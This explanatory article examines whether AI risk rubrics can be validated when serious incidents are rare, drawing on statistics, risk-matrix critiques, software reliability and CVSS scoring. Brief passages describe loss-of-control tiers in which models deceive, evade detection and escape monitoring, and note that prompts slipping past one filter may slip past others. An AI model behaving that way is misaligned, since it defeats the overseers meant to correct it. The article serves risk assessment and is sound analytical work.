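# Can AI risk scores be validated when serious incidents are rare and underreported?

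## What AI risk rubrics are and what validating one would mean

A risk rubric is a written rule that assigns an AI system, a model or an event to a level of risk or severity. AI companies use rubrics to decide when a new model needs extra safeguards. Government agencies use them to decide which projects need closer review, and researchers who collect reports of AI accidents use them to separate minor cases from serious ones. Each level is called a risk tier and has a name such as "low", "high" or "catastrophic". The assigned tier can determine whether a product goes on sale.

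Validating a rubric means checking, with evidence independent of the score, that the score means what people take it to mean. Weather forecasters can do this easily because rain is frequent and measured. For AI, the evidence is patchy for less severe harms, many of which are never recorded, and nearly absent for the most severe, few or none of which have happened. How much this matters depends on what kind of claim the rubric is used to make.

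### Three kinds of rubric

A severity scale grades events that have already happened. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. A language model rates each incident on five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, in 13 categories such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. In a forecasting survey, MIT FutureTech gave experts a closely related scale with numerical thresholds. For physical harm, level 3 means 1 to 99 casualties, level 4 means up to a million deaths, and level 5 means more than a million.

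A rating of this kind estimates roughly how much damage a past incident did and includes no probability. Because it covers one incident at a time, it leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. Equal ratings in different categories also don't mean equal harm. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, which describes an earlier version of the tool, Mylius (2025) expressly declined to equate a 4 for privacy with a 4 for physical harm.

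A likelihood-times-severity matrix looks forward. The assessor judges how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, finds the row and the column, and reads off the tier. An Australian government body publishes this one in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*:

| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
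| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |

A "high" rating here is a claim about the future of one particular use of AI, and in practice it also determines what officials must do next. Australian agencies must have an impact assessment in place by 15 December 2026 for uses covered by the government's AI policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's rules let officials stop early if every risk is rated low, but require a full assessment if any is rated medium or high.

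A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A tier 1 model completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. A tier 2 model has roughly the impact of an expert working on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out the model's escape from human control. OpenAI describes most of this scheme as exploratory.

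OpenAI calls these "risk tiers", though they describe ability. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object to conflating the two, because a capability is a source of risk and a capability score is an input to a risk estimate. A threshold therefore combines a claim that a model can do something now with a conjecture that a model with that ability makes severe harm materially more likely. For OpenAI, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, as it did in 2026 for critical cyber capabilities, so a model's tier may reflect missing evidence as much as demonstrated ability.

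### Four questions inside the word "valid"

The simplest test of any of these rubrics is inter-rater reliability, which is whether different raters put the same case in the same tier. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It equals observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters a lot when one tier dominates. If two raters each label 90 per cent of incidents "negligible" and the rest "serious" at random, they will agree on about 82 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but kappa will be about zero.

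Vague wording leads raters to give different scores. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) cites research in which people attached very different meanings to words for probability. Sometimes there is no second rater. According to the essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the safety document for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for every tracked category except AI self-improvement. Even perfect agreement would prove little by itself, since raters can make the same mistake.

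Validation can also compare scores with outcomes, by testing discrimination and calibration. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?*, written for American courts that score defendants on their risk of reoffending, distinguishes the two. Discrimination is how well a score ranks riskier cases above safer ones. It is commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case that ended in harm had a higher score than a randomly chosen case that did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 100 people a 40 per cent risk of reoffending, about 40 of them should reoffend.

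A rubric can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a hypothetical regulator might sort 3,000 AI systems into three tiers, each with a stated chance of a serious incident within a year, and then wait a year.

| Tier | Systems | Stated chance | Incidents expected | Incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| High | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 50 |

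The tiers are in the right order and the AUC is about 0.77, which is respectable, but every stated probability is ten times too high. This doesn't matter to an inspector who only wants to know where to look first, because dividing all the probabilities by ten would not change the ranking. But a minister who banned every system with a stated 50 per cent chance of a serious incident would ban 1,000 systems, 950 of which had no serious incident that year. The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. Giving all 3,000 systems the same 2 per cent probability would match the overall frequency almost exactly but would not rank the systems by risk.

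Validation also has to establish whether the score measures the harm it names. If the regulator's "serious incidents" were really customer complaints, good results would show that the rubric predicts complaints, but not whether it predicts injuries. Capability thresholds are the most vulnerable to this problem. Tests might prove that a model works like an expert on long software projects, but linking that ability to 50 deaths would still require a separate argument.

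### Tiers that are wrong before any data arrive

Some faults are visible in the rubric itself. On the MIT FutureTech scale, level 4 for financial loss ends at $10 billion and level 5 begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. Level 4 for physical harm runs from about 100 casualties, where level 3 ends, to a million deaths, so two events can get the same score even if one is ten thousand times larger than the other.

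A deeper fault of this sort is that risk matrices often fail to rank hazards correctly. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than a tenth. Many pairs get the same rating, and in others the smaller risk gets the higher rating. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, but arguably rates medium because each spill is negligible. The other spills 10 pounds once a week and rates high.

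The Australian matrix allows the same reversal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency takes "possible" to mean a 25 to 60 per cent chance in a year and "likely" to mean 60 to 90 per cent, and draws the line between moderate and major consequences at $1 million. Project A has a 26 per cent chance of losing $1.1 million, which is possible and major, so its risk is rated high. Project B has an 88 per cent chance of losing $950,000, which is likely and moderate, so its risk is rated medium. Yet the expected loss is $286,000 for A and $836,000 for B. Changing the bands would not prevent this, because two projects could still have nearly equal losses on either side of a consequence boundary and probabilities at opposite ends of two adjoining likelihood bands.

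Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the reason geometrically. On a plot of probability against severity, all the points with the same product lie on a downward-sloping curve, but the borders between cells are only vertical or horizontal. Every equal-risk curve therefore cuts through cells, so no colouring can give equal risks equal tiers throughout.

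Cox set three requirements for a risk matrix. Every risk in the top tier must exceed every risk in the bottom tier, a rise in both probability and severity must never jump from bottom to top without passing through the middle, and equal risks must be treated alike in the top and bottom tiers. It follows that the whole "rare" column and the whole "insignificant" row must take the lowest tier, and that the column and row next to them may not contain the highest. The Australian matrix breaks both rules because it rates rare and severe risks as medium, and unlikely and severe risks as high. This is probably because Cox's rules would give a rare catastrophe the same label as a rare nuisance, which few officials would accept.

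The problem is worse when frequency falls as severity rises, as it usually does, since mishaps are common and disasters are rare. Cox took a two-by-two matrix, with each axis running from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5, and placed hazards along a downward line such as frequency = 0.75 − severity. A hazard with severity 0.10 and frequency 0.65 is rated medium, though its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065, while one with severity 0.35 and frequency 0.40 is rated low with a risk of 0.14. Every medium hazard on that line has a lower risk than every low one, so the matrix ranks them less accurately than a coin toss would, a result Cox called "worse than useless".

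Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked whether more frequent risks were less severe in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. They found a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity, and risks within the "low" tier alone differed by a factor of a thousand. They still judged the practical damage limited, and advised continuing to use matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

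A better defence of coarse risk tiers than convenience is that a tier can be a rule about what to do, and a coarse rule can be a good one. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) sets out such a rule for heavy rain in Sydney. Its severity categories are rainfall above 100, 150 and 200 millimetres in a day, and its likelihood bands change at 10, 40 and 70 per cent. A forecaster who gives a 66 per cent chance of more than 100 millimetres rates that category "likely", which in the paper's example leads to an orange warning. Two forecasters with the same probabilities must issue the same warning. Rain gauges record the outcome, and a scoring formula gives forecasters the best expected score when they follow the rule.

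Wall adds that the colours always reflect somebody's preferences. A person who dreads large losses can, without error, rank a rare disaster above a frequent nuisance with a larger expected loss. That justifies some of Cox's reversals, but not the one between projects A and B, where the losses are almost the same and one is more than three times as likely. The defence works best when the categories are defined by numbers and the outcomes occur often enough to score. "Broadly equivalent to an expert human" has no number, and the outcomes that OpenAI's tiers address have mostly not occurred.

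### Reading a record of harm

Comparing tiers with outcomes also means accounting for exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Ten incidents from a chatbot with a thousand users suggest a much higher rate than ten from one with a hundred million.

Reporting probability is the chance that an incident that happens is recorded. Suppose it was one in ten for the hypothetical regulator. Then 500 incidents occurred in the high tier, 100 in the medium and 10 in the low, and the rubric was perfectly calibrated. The table would look the same if every incident had been recorded and the rubric had overestimated their number tenfold.

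A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Databases differ in how they treat near misses. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an older coding scheme, "severe" covers cases in which a small number of people were, or almost were, killed or gravely injured. Of 100 incidents coded for the distinction, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. A count of severe incidents under that scheme can therefore include events that caused no severe harm.

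Harm has a heavy tail when a few very large events make up much of the total. If 999 incidents cost $10,000 each and the thousandth costs $1 billion, the last one accounts for 99 per cent of the damage and raises the average cost from $10,000 to about $1 million. Nobody could have predicted it from the costs of the first 999.

### The top tier and its missing outcomes

More time and fuller reporting would ease some of these difficulties but would not remove one that affects the highest tier. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) distinguishes inherent risk, the level before any new controls, from residual risk, the level after them. Officials rate the inherent risk, but if they then control the risk as they should, the outcomes they observe reflect the residual risk.

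OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold. If nothing terrible happens after deployment, the rating may have been right and the safeguards effective, or the rating may have been wrong and the safeguards unnecessary. It is also possible that the rating was right and the safeguards were useless, but nobody tried to misuse the model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require releasing some models rated High without safeguards, which the threshold is meant to prevent.

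Vatanpour and colleagues had the same problem with infections spread through blood. None of the 12 infections fell into their matrix's high or very high risk tiers, most likely because years of risk management had focused on reducing such risks. They had to generate artificial data points to finish testing Cox's argument.

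## How much rare and underreported events can tell us

A record with no incidents is weak evidence about risk, and we can calculate how weak. Suppose serious incidents occur at random in a class of AI systems, at a constant rate of λ per system-year (one system running for one year). The number of incidents in n system-years then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, with a mean of λn. The chance of no incidents is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn reaches 2.996. So after n system-years without an incident, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

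Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a procedure. For example, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 1 per cent.

If a risk tier represents a maximum annual probability of a serious incident, the same formula gives the number of system-years without a recorded serious incident that an assessor needs to support the tier.

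| Maximum annual probability | Quiet system-years needed if every incident is recorded | Needed if one incident in ten is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

The limit means that a rate above 3/n would have produced an empty record less than 5 per cent of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 3/n. Thirty system-years without an incident are therefore a good reason to reject a rate of 1 in 10 or worse. But that record had a 74 per cent chance of occurring if the true rate is 1 in 100, and a 99.97 per cent chance if it is 1 in 100,000, so it barely helps to choose between those two rates. An incident can count against a low rate much sooner than a lack of incidents can support one. If the rate were 1 in 100,000,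 the chance of an incident in the first 100 system-years would be only 0.1 per cent, so one such incident would seriously damage the claim that the rate is that low.

The system-years also have to be independent chances for something to go wrong. If a thousand copies of a model receive the same faulty update on the same day, they are closer to one independent chance than to a thousand.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that upper limits also become more pessimistic when an assessor combines several of them. If a rubric covers ten kinds of disaster and none has happened in 300 system-years, each kind gets an upper limit of 1 per cent a year. Adding these limits gives 10 per cent for a disaster of any kind, but the same record supports a limit of 1 per cent for all ten together.

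### When incidents go unreported

If each incident has the same probability r of being recorded, independently of the others, recorded incidents also follow a Poisson distribution, with a mean of λ × n × r. If no incidents are recorded, the upper limit on λ becomes 3/(nr). If r is 10 per cent, every requirement in the table grows tenfold.

A record with incidents in it has the same weakness, because it lets us estimate only the product λ × r. That is why the hypothetical regulator described earlier could not tell heavy underreporting from a rubric that overstated the risk. Ten times as much data of the same sort would make that estimate more precise but would not separate λ from r. To separate them, an assessor needs outside information, such as an audit that searches a random sample of systems for incidents, whether or not anyone reported them.

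Underreporting preserves the ranking of tiers only if it is equally bad in all of them. If inspectors watch high-tier systems more closely and catch five times the share of incidents, the high tier will show five times the recorded rate even when the tiers are equally dangerous. A rubric could then appear to discriminate well only because officials look harder at the systems it scores as high-risk. This is mainly a problem for the lower and middle tiers, because a catastrophe would be hard to hide, although the near misses before it might not be.

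An assessor who can't measure the reporting probability can assume a range for it and check which conclusions hold throughout that range. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests applying bounds of this kind, developed by the economist Charles Manski, to AI incident data. The hypothetical regulator recorded 50 incidents in the high tier, 10 in the medium and 1 in the low, with 1,000 systems in each. If the reporting probability is between 10 and 50 per cent, and may differ between tiers, the true numbers are 100 to 500, 20 to 100, and 2 to 10. The order of the tiers stays the same, except that the high and medium tiers could tie at 100. If reporting could be as low as 5 per cent, the medium tier might have had 200 incidents and the high tier 100, so the regulator could no longer say which was riskier.

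These intervals would be even wider if they included chance variation. Publishing them is still more honest than publishing a single corrected figure, because the regulator has to state an assumption about reporting that others can dispute.

Incident records can also omit important details. A driverless car's safety monitor can fail by braking when it shouldn't or by not braking when it should, but a log may count failures without giving their type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

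### When a few events do most of the harm

The analysis so far counts every incident equally, however much harm it caused. When harm has a heavy tail, an assessor can have a complete record of over a thousand incidents and still know little about the expected damage.

The usual model is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest harm that counts as an incident, the chance that an incident causes more than x in harm is (m/x)^α. The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. The mean harm is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average harm of the recorded incidents never converges to a fixed value, however many there are.

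If the tail index is 1.1, the chance that an incident does more than 1,000 times the minimum harm is 1,000^(−1.1), or about 1 in 2,000. But such incidents account for 1,000^(−0.1), or about half, of all expected harm. A record of 1,200 incidents has a 55 per cent chance of containing none of them. The average harm in a record without them would typically be about 5.5 times the minimum, while the true mean is 11 times the minimum.

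Fitting a curve to the recorded incidents and extrapolating is of limited help. Even if the analyst knew that the distribution was exactly Pareto, 1,200 incidents would leave the tail index uncertain by about 0.06 either way, so the mean could be anywhere from about 7 to 27 times the minimum.

Researchers disagree about whether the Pareto curve is the right model. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) estimated a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost in a data breach, which implies an infinite mean. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) instead described breach sizes with a log-normal distribution, which also produces very large events but has a finite mean.

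*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) found an index of about 0.5 for deaths in the larger interstate wars since 1823. It concluded that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last roughly another century before anyone could distinguish it from luck. *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, 2020) used a different method on similar data and found evidence that wars became less deadly from about 1950.

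Researchers have had much the same argument about epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, estimated a tail index below 1 from the death tolls of 72 major epidemics. Corral (2021), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed their data and found that a log-normal curve could fit them equally well.

The mean can't literally be infinite, because no war or epidemic can kill more people than there are. In practice, a tail index below 1 means that the average depends on the maximum possible death toll, which the record doesn't show. The competing curves agree where there are many events and diverge where there are few or none, so it is hard to tell from the data which is right. Nobody has a tail index for AI incidents that deserves more trust than the ones for wars and epidemics.

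### Why the starting assumption decides the answer

Because the record provides so little information, an assessor has to use other knowledge too, and Bayesian statistics is the standard way to do this. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown incident rate before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Assessors with different priors reach similar posteriors when there are many events, but their posteriors may barely differ from their priors when there are none.

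Two hypothetical assessors use Gamma distributions, a convenient family of priors for rates. A Gamma prior with parameters a (its shape) and b has a mean of a/b, and after k incidents in t years the mean becomes (a + k)/(b + t), so b acts like years of earlier observation. Both assessors choose a shape of 0.5, which leaves them very uncertain. The first expects a rate of 1 in 100 a year, which makes b equal to 50, and the second expects 1 in 100,000, which makes it 50,000.

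After ten years without an incident, the first assessor's estimate falls to 0.5/60, or 1 in 120. The second's falls to 0.5/50,010, still almost exactly 1 in 100,000. The estimates started 1,000-fold apart and are now 833-fold apart. An incident would triple both, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. It would take about 5,500 years without an incident to bring them within a factor of ten of each other.

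An assessor who wants a prior that expresses no opinion must still choose among several, which give different estimates. If an event hasn't happened in 100 trials, a uniform prior gives an estimated probability of 1 in 102, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 1 in 202. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that assessors should put their real knowledge into the prior and say so openly, because a deliberately cautious figure may backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation.

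### Software that must almost never fail

Computer scientists faced this problem decades ago with aircraft, for which regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined what a period of failure-free operation could prove. With a flat prior on the failure rate, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 10,000 is only 9 per cent.

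They then asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the person already had to put that chance at about 46 per cent, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

A good track record with earlier systems doesn't help much either. If a development method has produced n safe systems out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion about its reliability, the expected chance that the next system will be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose last eight systems were all safe, the chance that the ninth will be safe is nine in ten. This estimate is probably generous, because it relies on the new system being similar to the old ones.

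Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini examined a command and control system in which the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems that found about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

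Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for one failure would be 1.1 million years if one copy were tested, about 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. They thought ten copies were about the most anyone could usually afford.

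Engineers had hoped to avoid this by running three separately written programs and letting them vote. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But someone has to show that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the pair actually failed together once in 10 million hours, there would most likely be no joint failures in a 100-year test, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the programs failed independently.

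An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson also gave direct evidence against independence. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. AI companies have the same problem when they put several safeguards around a model. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently, and a prompt that gets past one filter may be more likely to get past the next.

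In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message from 20 years earlier. But they corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on the reliability that can be validated, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it had changed as cheaper computing allowed much longer simulated tests. With longer tests, it became more important to question whether the simulation was realistic and whether the system's answers were judged correctly.

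### Conservative Bayesian inference

Some of the same researchers responded to this impasse in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). The paper starts from the view that nobody can be certain of a safety claim and that expert judgement will continue to play a part. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to rely on that judgement as little as possible. An assessor may be unable to defend a whole prior distribution but able to defend one fact about it, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate meets the engineers' target. Infinitely many priors fit that fact, so the assessor finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion and claims only that conclusion.

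Suppose the assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that a system's rate of serious incidents is below 1 in 1,000 a year, and the engineers were aiming for 1 in 100,000. If no incidents have occurred, the worst prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at the target and all the rest just above the limit being claimed. The formula in Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, then gives these requirements:

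| Prior confidence that the target was met | Quiet system-years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,200 |
| 50% | 3,000 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three would require 3,000 in every case. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. A confident assessor would need 69 million fatality-free miles and a doubtful one 476 million, while the classical method requires 275 million.

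The method is an improvement because it stops assessors from introducing unjustified optimism through the shape of a prior they chose for convenience. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered an assessor who wants about 99 per cent confidence that software will handle its next 46 tasks. The assessor needs to see 4,602 successes in a row with a uniform prior, but 46,861 with the worst prior that matches the uniform one at just two points.

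But the method can't supply the prior confidence it relies on. The last row of the table shows that an assessor who is already 95 per cent confident needs no data, but anyone else must find grounds for that confidence elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. That is plausible for a device that stops a car, but much less so for a large language model, whose inner workings nobody can check in that way. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the target, however many years pass without incidents. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that for extremely low failure rates the prior assumptions still strongly influence the result.

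Developers also keep replacing AI systems, which complicates validation. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence still counts after an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, all the old version's miles count. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, the new version needs more than a quarter as many miles as the old version did. At 80 per cent, it needs about two and a half times as many as the old version did, because the assessor has no separate reason to think that the new version meets the original target.

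*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) reports a similar calculation for vehicles that move to a new environment. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding up to 1,000 from the old one raised confidence from 84 per cent to about 90 per cent. Confidence levelled off there because the prior assumptions limited how much evidence from the old setting could raise it.

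A more practical use of incident-free operation is to decide how fast to expand a system's use. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes starting small and using each period of safe operation to justify a somewhat larger one, while keeping the expected number of accidents acceptable throughout. This requires less evidence than certifying the system for its whole life. It suits harms that grow with the scale of use, but offers little protection against harms that a single early failure could cause.

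### How many events a ranking needs

Ranking systems by risk is easier than estimating their absolute rates, but it may still take more than a few events. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, using simulations built from the records of about 3 million mental health patients. They trained models to predict self-harm within 90 days of a visit, with between 5,000 and a million simulated patients and event rates of roughly 0.5, 0.9 and 1.8 per cent. They repeated each combination of sample size and event rate 2,500 times and compared the estimated AUC with the AUC in a separate large sample.

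The results depended on the number of events, not on how rare they were. The error in the average AUC estimate was close to zero once there were about 1,837 events, whatever the event rate. The smallest samples at the lowest rate contained only about 23 events. With so few, ordinary logistic regression produced a model with a true AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.86 when fitted to data from a million patients.

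Testing a rubric written in advance takes far fewer events than this, because Minus and colleagues were also fitting models with 149 predictors. The hypothetical regulator's three tiers had an AUC of about 0.77 based on 61 recorded incidents, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way by a standard approximation. With only six incidents in similar proportions, the margin would be about 0.12, and the result would still suggest that the tiers are better than chance. An AUC can't be calculated if there are no incidents.

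Testing why some systems are riskier takes more data. To test whether greater automation at least triples the chance of harm, Srivastava and Sah set a target of more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. They would also need to know how many systems of each kind were in use.

Even a good ranking leads to many false alarms when the harm is rare. In Minus and colleagues' largest samples, one type of model had an AUC of about 0.83 to 0.85 at every event rate. But among the 1 per cent of patients it rated most at risk, 38 per cent harmed themselves when the overall rate was 1.8 per cent, and only 14 per cent did when it was 0.5 per cent. A regulator who acted on a similar ranking of AI systems would have to expect most flagged systems to be harmless.

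### Disasters that leave no observers

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that estimates of catastrophic risk are biased because people can only look back on a past that observers survived. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share that include a catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, this share is about 9 per cent, so survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would put it far too low.

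Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this is not a bias like ordinary survivorship bias. The disagreement is over whether survival counts as evidence. An assessor who takes survival for granted should learn almost nothing from a quiet past if Q, the chance of surviving a catastrophe, is tiny, because survivors would almost always see a quiet past whatever the risk. But one can reply that people were less likely to be here at all if the risk was high, so their existence is a reason to think it was low. On that view, a quiet past is evidence of safety in the normal way and needs no correction.

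The anthropic shadow may not matter much for natural disasters. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) applied a version of the zero-event bound to the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. They concluded that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000, and that survivorship bias was unlikely to change this. They offered no such assurance about dangers that early humans never faced, for which the record is very short. Five years without a worldwide catastrophe from AI would put an upper limit of 0.6 a year on its rate, which is still high, with or without an anthropic shadow.

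## Software vulnerability scores tested against real attacks

Software security has a long record of outcomes, which most AI risk rubrics lack. Researchers and companies publish tens of thousands of software flaws a year, and security firms run sensors that record which ones attackers try to use. These records made it possible to check the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used rubric, against thousands of real attacks.

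A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Each published vulnerability gets an identifier on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The US National Vulnerability Database publishes CVSS scores from 0 to 10, and many organisations use them to decide what to fix first because they can't fix everything. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which the median company fixed about 15 per cent of its open vulnerabilities in a month.

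### How CVSS produces a number

An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, and a formula converts the answers into a score. Version 2, which the early tests used, has six questions, three about how hard the attack is and three about the damage.

| Question | Possible answers and their weights |
|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? | On the machine 0.395, on a neighbouring network 0.646, anywhere on the network 1 |
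| How complex is the attack? | High 0.35, medium 0.61, low 0.71 |
| How often must the attacker log in? | More than once 0.45, once 0.56, never 0.704 |
| How much confidentiality, integrity and availability is lost? (one answer for each) | None 0, partial 0.275, complete 0.66 |

Exploitability is 20 times the product of the first three weights. Impact is 10.41 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)), where C, I and A are the three damage weights. The score is 1.176 × (0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5), rounded to one decimal place, or zero if there is no impact.

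Flaws that pose very different dangers can get almost the same overall score. A flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit without logging in, but that gives only partial control, has an exploitability of 10.0, an impact of 6.4 and an overall score of 7.5. If the attack is complex but gives complete control, exploitability falls to 4.9, impact rises to 10.0 and the overall score is 7.6. *On the Use of Fine-grained Vulnerable Code Statements for Software Vulnerability Assessment* (2022) warns against relying on the overall score because a hard-to-exploit flaw with a medium score can still do great damage.

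Critics object that the arithmetic has no empirical basis. The answers are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no measured distances between them. An attack from anywhere is easier than one that needs access to the machine, but that ranking doesn't justify weights of 1 and 0.395. Experts chose the weights by judgement rather than estimating them from attacks or losses. Later versions changed the questions and the calculation, but they still turn ordinal answers into a number.

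Analysts can also give different answers. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) used earlier research and a discussion with three experienced evaluators to identify common types of flaw that people might rate inconsistently.

### A case-control study of exploited flaws

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested CVSS scores with a case-control study, the kind of study that linked smoking to lung cancer. Such studies compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. The cases were 1,277 flaws that the antivirus company Symantec had found being exploited by viruses or network attacks. The comparison flaws came from three lists: 49,599 in the National Vulnerability Database, 8,122 with published demonstration code, and 114 in attack kits that criminals sold to each other.

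The raw counts are kinder to CVSS than its critics are:

| CVSS score | Flaws in the national database | Flaws in Symantec's attack data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or above | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to 8.9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

Flaws in the higher-scoring groups were more likely to be exploited, and the counts imply an AUC of about 0.70. But Symantec had no record of attacks on more than 90 per cent of the flaws in the top group, and about half of the exploited flaws were outside it.

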